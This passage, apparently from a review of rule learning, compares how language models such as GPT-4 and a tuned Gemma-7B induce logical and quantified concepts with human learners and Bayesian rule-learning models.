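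Transformers learned to treat order-1 sequences correctly even when these made up only a tenth of the training data. As the share of order-1 sequences rose, order-3 statistics became harder to learn, and some networks used the simpler method for every sequence. LSTMs needed considerably more capacity than transformers to distinguish the two kinds of sequence.

The result was less clear for order-2 sequences, which never occurred in training. A learner limited to orders 1 and 3 should treat them as order 3, since order 1 cannot explain them. The transformer stopped using the order-1 method, but its predictions were about as close to order-2 as to order-3 statistics. The Bayesian account describes the network well on its training mixture but less exactly outside it.

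### GPT-4 and the first bit

Deora and colleagues then tested GPT-4 with labelled strings of five to seven bits. In the ambiguous prompts, both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three particular bits" (for instance the second, fourth and fifth) fitted every example. The two rules gave different answers for the last string, which GPT-4 had to label. Across 50 prompts, GPT-4's answers matched the first bit.

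The first bit is a simpler rule than the majority by both formula length (one feature mention against five) and average sensitivity (1 against 1.5). It also has the most conspicuous position in the string. A learner that compares strings by similarity would favour the first bit too. If each mismatching bit multiplies similarity by a quarter, as in the earlier exemplar calculation, and the examples cover all the strings on which the two rules agree, this learner will follow the first bit on three out of four queries where the rules disagree. A preference for particular features could have the same effect. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT models showed systematic preferences among features when the prompt did not settle which rule applied.

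A second set of prompts was meant to show that GPT-4 could also learn the majority rule, but these prompts do not distinguish that rule from "the opposite of the first bit". There were only two possible labels, and the majority label differed from the first bit in every example and in the final query, so both rules always gave the same answer. GPT-4's answers mostly agreed with the majority, but it could have answered every query correctly using only the first bit, so the experiment does not show that it ever computed a majority.

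### The human experiment in text

For a closer comparison with people, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, reused the concepts and examples of Piantadosi and colleagues, whose participants learned the meaning of "wudsy" from sets of objects. They wrote each object as text, such as "medium blue rectangle". Before each new set, the prompt listed all the earlier sets with their correct labels. They count 112 rules, of which 34 need only Boolean operators and 78 also need quantifiers.

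The table gives the proportion of correct labels in the last quarter of each list, when a learner has had the most evidence. The GPT-2 models can process only 14 of the 25 sets, so their row has a separate human baseline.

| Learner | Released | Boolean rules | Quantified rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 2024 | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 2023 | 95.3% | 75.4% |
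| Llama-2-70B | 2023 | 91.6% | 74.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 2023 | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 85.7% | 69.7% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 2023 | 82.9% | 66.6% |
| Gemma-2B | 2024 | 81.2% | 75.4% |
| People | – | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-2 (smallest), 14 sets | 2019 | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| People, 14 sets | – | 90.0% | 75.3% |

Several models matched the average person on the Boolean rules. GPT-4 scored in the bottom quarter of human scores on 17% of the 112 rules and Gemma-7B on 12.5%, about as often as a randomly chosen participant would (18%). *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) had found GPT-4 well below human accuracy on the same task. Loo and colleagues suggest that different prompts or later updates to GPT-4 may explain the difference.

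Accuracy is a much weaker measure of what a model has learned on the quantified rules than on the Boolean rules. The smallest GPT-2 does far worse than GPT-4 on the Boolean rules but comes within three percentage points of it on the quantified ones. A learner can evidently label about 70% of the objects correctly on the quantified rules without any idea of the true rule.

### The rules GPT-4 stated

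Loo and colleagues next asked GPT-4 to state its rule before it labelled each new set. To check each rule against the labels, they turned it into code, using GPT-3.5 for first drafts. They compared GPT-4's rules with the most probable rule from a Bayesian model that used Piantadosi and colleagues' best grammar.

After the last labelled set, GPT-4's rule was equivalent to the true one for 44.1% of the Boolean concepts, compared with 82.4% for the Bayesian model's rule. GPT-4's labels were still right 93.4% of the time in the last quarter, because many of its wrong rules were good approximations. For example, when the true rule was "circle implies blue", which excludes only circles that are not blue, GPT-4 gave "rectangle or triangle", which fits 93% of the labels.

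Many of the stated rules were long lists of features. For "small and blue", GPT-4 gave "small blue (circle or rectangle or triangle)", which lists every shape unnecessarily. For "blue or small", it gave "small (triangle or rectangle)", which fits only 70% of the labels. The Bayesian model's rules were shorter but not always sensible. For "circle and blue", its best rule was "larger than itself", which no object satisfies. This rule still fitted 91% of the labels because so few objects were blue circles.

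GPT-4 had particular trouble with the three concepts built on "exclusive or". Its final rules for them fitted 74%, 71% and 53% of the labels it had seen, whereas the Bayesian model expressed all three exactly with "if and only if". GPT-4 seems to have been better at classifying objects by these concepts than at stating the rules. When it did not have to state a rule, its accuracy averaged 98.7% over the 34 Boolean concepts, so even if all of its errors had fallen on these three, it would have averaged about 85% on them.

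GPT-4's labels agreed with its own stated rule 96.3% of the time. Loo and colleagues take this as a sign that both come from a common representation, but GPT-4 wrote the rule first and could have applied it when producing the labels. Its accuracy on the Boolean concepts also dropped by about five points when it had to state a rule, which suggests that stating one changed how it did the task.

On the quantified concepts, none of GPT-4's final rules was equivalent to the true rule, and none used a quantifier. The Bayesian model recovered the true rule for 22.7% of these concepts. Loo and colleagues also checked every rule GPT-4 stated for a random sample of 16 of the concepts. Quantifiers appeared in 4.4% of those rules, all of which were wrong. GPT-4 usually combined the features of earlier positive examples. For "one of the smallest", its final rule was "large or (medium triangle) or (small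 (rectangle or triangle))", which fits 35% of the labels, less than the 50% expected from random guessing. Nothing in the prompt indicated that an object's label might depend on the other objects, and Loo and colleagues note that mentioning quantifiers could have changed the result.

They also suggest, more boldly, that people may not strongly prefer short rules either. Perhaps people, like GPT-4, patch a rule by adding features as new examples arrive. Nobody has good data on the rules people would state in this task, since participants' descriptions in the original experiment were much vaguer than their behaviour. Piantadosi and colleagues provide evidence against the suggestion. They found that without a preference for short rules, their best Boolean language explained only 6% of the variance in the difficulty of Boolean concepts. But that finding assumes a Bayesian learner, and a learner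 that patches its rules might find long rules hard even without preferring short ones.

### Tuning a model on people's answers

Piantadosi and colleagues had fitted their Bayesian models to human responses, so Loo and colleagues did the same with a language model. They chose Gemma-7B, whose weights are public, and adjusted about 2% of its parameters. They trained it to predict the proportion of people who had called each object in the training lists "wudsy". They then tested the model on the second list for each rule, as Piantadosi and colleagues had done.

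The tuned model explained 84.8% of the variance in people's responses, significantly more than the Bayesian model. (Piantadosi and colleagues reported 66% for their best language.) Another copy, tuned on the correct labels, became more accurate but explained only 57.6%. The close fit therefore came from learning how people respond, including their mistakes, and not just from learning the rules.

The two kinds of model also failed in different ways. When the tuned model mastered a rule, its accuracy usually rose and fell at the same points as people's. The Bayesian model mastered more rules, including some that most people never learned. But on the rule "same colour as another object", people and the Bayesian model did well by the end, while the tuned model stayed near chance.

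The training and test lists came from the same 112 rules, so the model could have learned patterns specific to each rule. To check this, Loo and colleagues tuned another copy on 92 rules and tested it on the remaining 20. It fitted people's responses about as well as the copy tuned on all 112. However, the held-out rules shared parts with the others, so tuning on "circle or blue but not both" partly prepares a model for the same rule with "not blue" in place of "blue".

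Two concepts from Ellis's study, "has the majority colour in the current set" and "has the minority colour in the current set", were a harder test because none of the 112 rules involves comparing how common the colours in a set are. People learn both concepts quickly, but the tuned model behaved almost exactly like the untuned one on them. Adding the minority concept to its training raised the variance it explained on the majority concept from 0 to only 22%.

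### A new theory or a better fit

Loo and colleagues set two conditions for a language model to count as a rival theory of human concept learning. It must fit people at least as well as the symbolic models do, and it must not merely implement one of those models, as Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that neural networks might. They argue that the results meet both conditions, because the tuned model fits better, nobody built logical operators into it, and its stated rules differ in kind from the Bayesian model's. Such a theory could also explain where the primitives come from, whereas a grammar has them specified in advance.

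The long, patched rules came from GPT-4 without tuning, while the close fit to people's responses came from a tuned Gemma-7B. No one asked the tuned Gemma for its rules, and in Ellis's study GPT-4 alone explained only about 42% of the variance in people's responses. Long rules and a close fit might therefore not occur in the same model.

The comparison of fits is also uneven, because the best grammar for the Boolean concepts had 27 free parameters, while the tuned two per cent of the seven-billion-parameter model amounts to 140 million. Testing on new lists guards against memorising the old ones, but participants' general habits, such as how soon they forget an example or how often they say "yes", would carry over to any list. Results on the majority concepts suggest that tuning taught the model to use familiar parts as people do, but not to bring in new ones as people can.

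A better fit does show that Gemma-7B is not computing the same thing as that particular Bayesian model, but not how the two differ. Loo and colleagues acknowledge that the language model could have different primitives, a different way of weighing hypotheses, or both. They cannot tell from its English whether its "or" means the logical "or", and they expect the best evidence to come from studying the network's internal signals. Until someone identifies its primitives, the tuned model predicts people's answers but does not show which rules people find simple. Its account of learning is also doubtful, since no child learns "and" from as much text as Gemma needed.

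### Language models as proposers

Ellis combined language models with Bayesian inference over rules. In his model, a language model reads the examples and proposes rules in English. A second language model, Codex, translates each rule into a short program, and running the program shows which objects the rule includes. Ellis's model then removes duplicate rules and weights the rest by Bayes' rule, treating them as the only possible rules. Like Rational Rules, it averages over the weighted rules, but it uses about a hundred English sentences instead of an infinite set of formulas.

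On the logical concepts, the model explained 81% of the variance in people's responses to the first 15 sets of objects when GPT-4 proposed 100 rules for each new set. This was slightly more than a Bayesian program learner explained with about a million proposals per set, or about a billion in all. The model can also give verbal explanations of people's mistakes. When the true rule was "the largest object, provided it is blue", the model inferred "the largest blue object", and the participants apparently did too.

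The model was flexible enough to learn two further concepts, the majority colour and the minority colour. Sixteen new participants learned both within a few sets. The model, whose prior Ellis had fitted to the older concepts, predicted that the majority colour would take two sets and the minority colour four, but people needed only three for the minority colour. GPT-4 could express both concepts because English has words for them, whereas the program learner could not express either with its 28 primitives.

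None of this directly supports a preference for short rules. Ellis tried two priors. The first was the probability that a small language model assigns to the sentence, which penalises length because each extra word multiplies the total by another probability. It did poorly on the logical concepts because it was too sensitive to wording. The second, which succeeded, turned each sentence into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and gave each number a weight fitted to human judgements. Length affects this prior only if those numbers happen to reflect it.

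The language used to write the hypotheses also mattered. On Tenenbaum's number game, rules written in English predicted people's ratings very closely, but rules written as programs predicted them much less well, even though the prior was fitted to the same judgements in both cases.

The proposing model adds its own bias, because a rule that it never proposes gets no weight. A rule with a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming up in each proposal has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 100 proposals, however strongly the prior and the examples favour it. Ellis's equations can in principle correct for these unequal chances, but the correction needs probabilities that are not available from GPT-4.

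### Revising a few hypotheses at a time

The order of the examples affects people but not an ideal Bayesian learner, for whom the likelihoods multiply to the same product in any order. People who see the numbers 30, 31 and 33, followed by 24, 21, 36 and 39, tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and stay with it, although the later numbers suggest multiples of three. If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the exception.

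In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) reproduced this effect with a model that keeps only a limited number of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is an English description with a matching program. When a new example arrives, GPT-4 revises some hypotheses in response. The model then reweights all of them by Bayes' rule, drops improbable ones and duplicates probable ones. This is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, which Goodman and colleagues had compared to a person testing one hypothesis after another. Early examples keep their influence because they decide which hypotheses survive. People who had to memorise other numbers during the task stuck more firmly to their first idea, and the model showed the same pattern when it kept 20 hypotheses instead of 70.

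Here the prior does favour short descriptions, but by a different amount in each task. For number concepts, each extra word divides the prior by e, about 2.7. For rules that transform lists of numbers, the prior is inversely proportional to the length of the description, and for a game about arrangements of coloured shapes, it is inversely proportional to the square of the number of words. A ten-word description is therefore about 1/148 as probable as a five-word one in the first task, half as probable in the second and a quarter as probable in the third. Piriyakulkij and colleagues set the strength of this preference separately for each domain, and their results do not identify a single strength that people use.

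The number of proposals also affected how closely the model matched people. On 250 list-transforming rules, the model with five proposals per example predicted people's accuracy better than an earlier program-search model with 500,000. In the game with shapes, more proposals improved the match up to a point, then worsened it. A learner with a fixed prior can therefore become less like people by searching more thoroughly, and a study that compares only priors would miss this.

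Piriyakulkij and colleagues used GPT-4 as their main language model, although the work dates from 2026. They avoided newer models trained to reason step by step because, they argue, such training rewards a single correct answer, whereas Bayesian inference needs many plausible ones.
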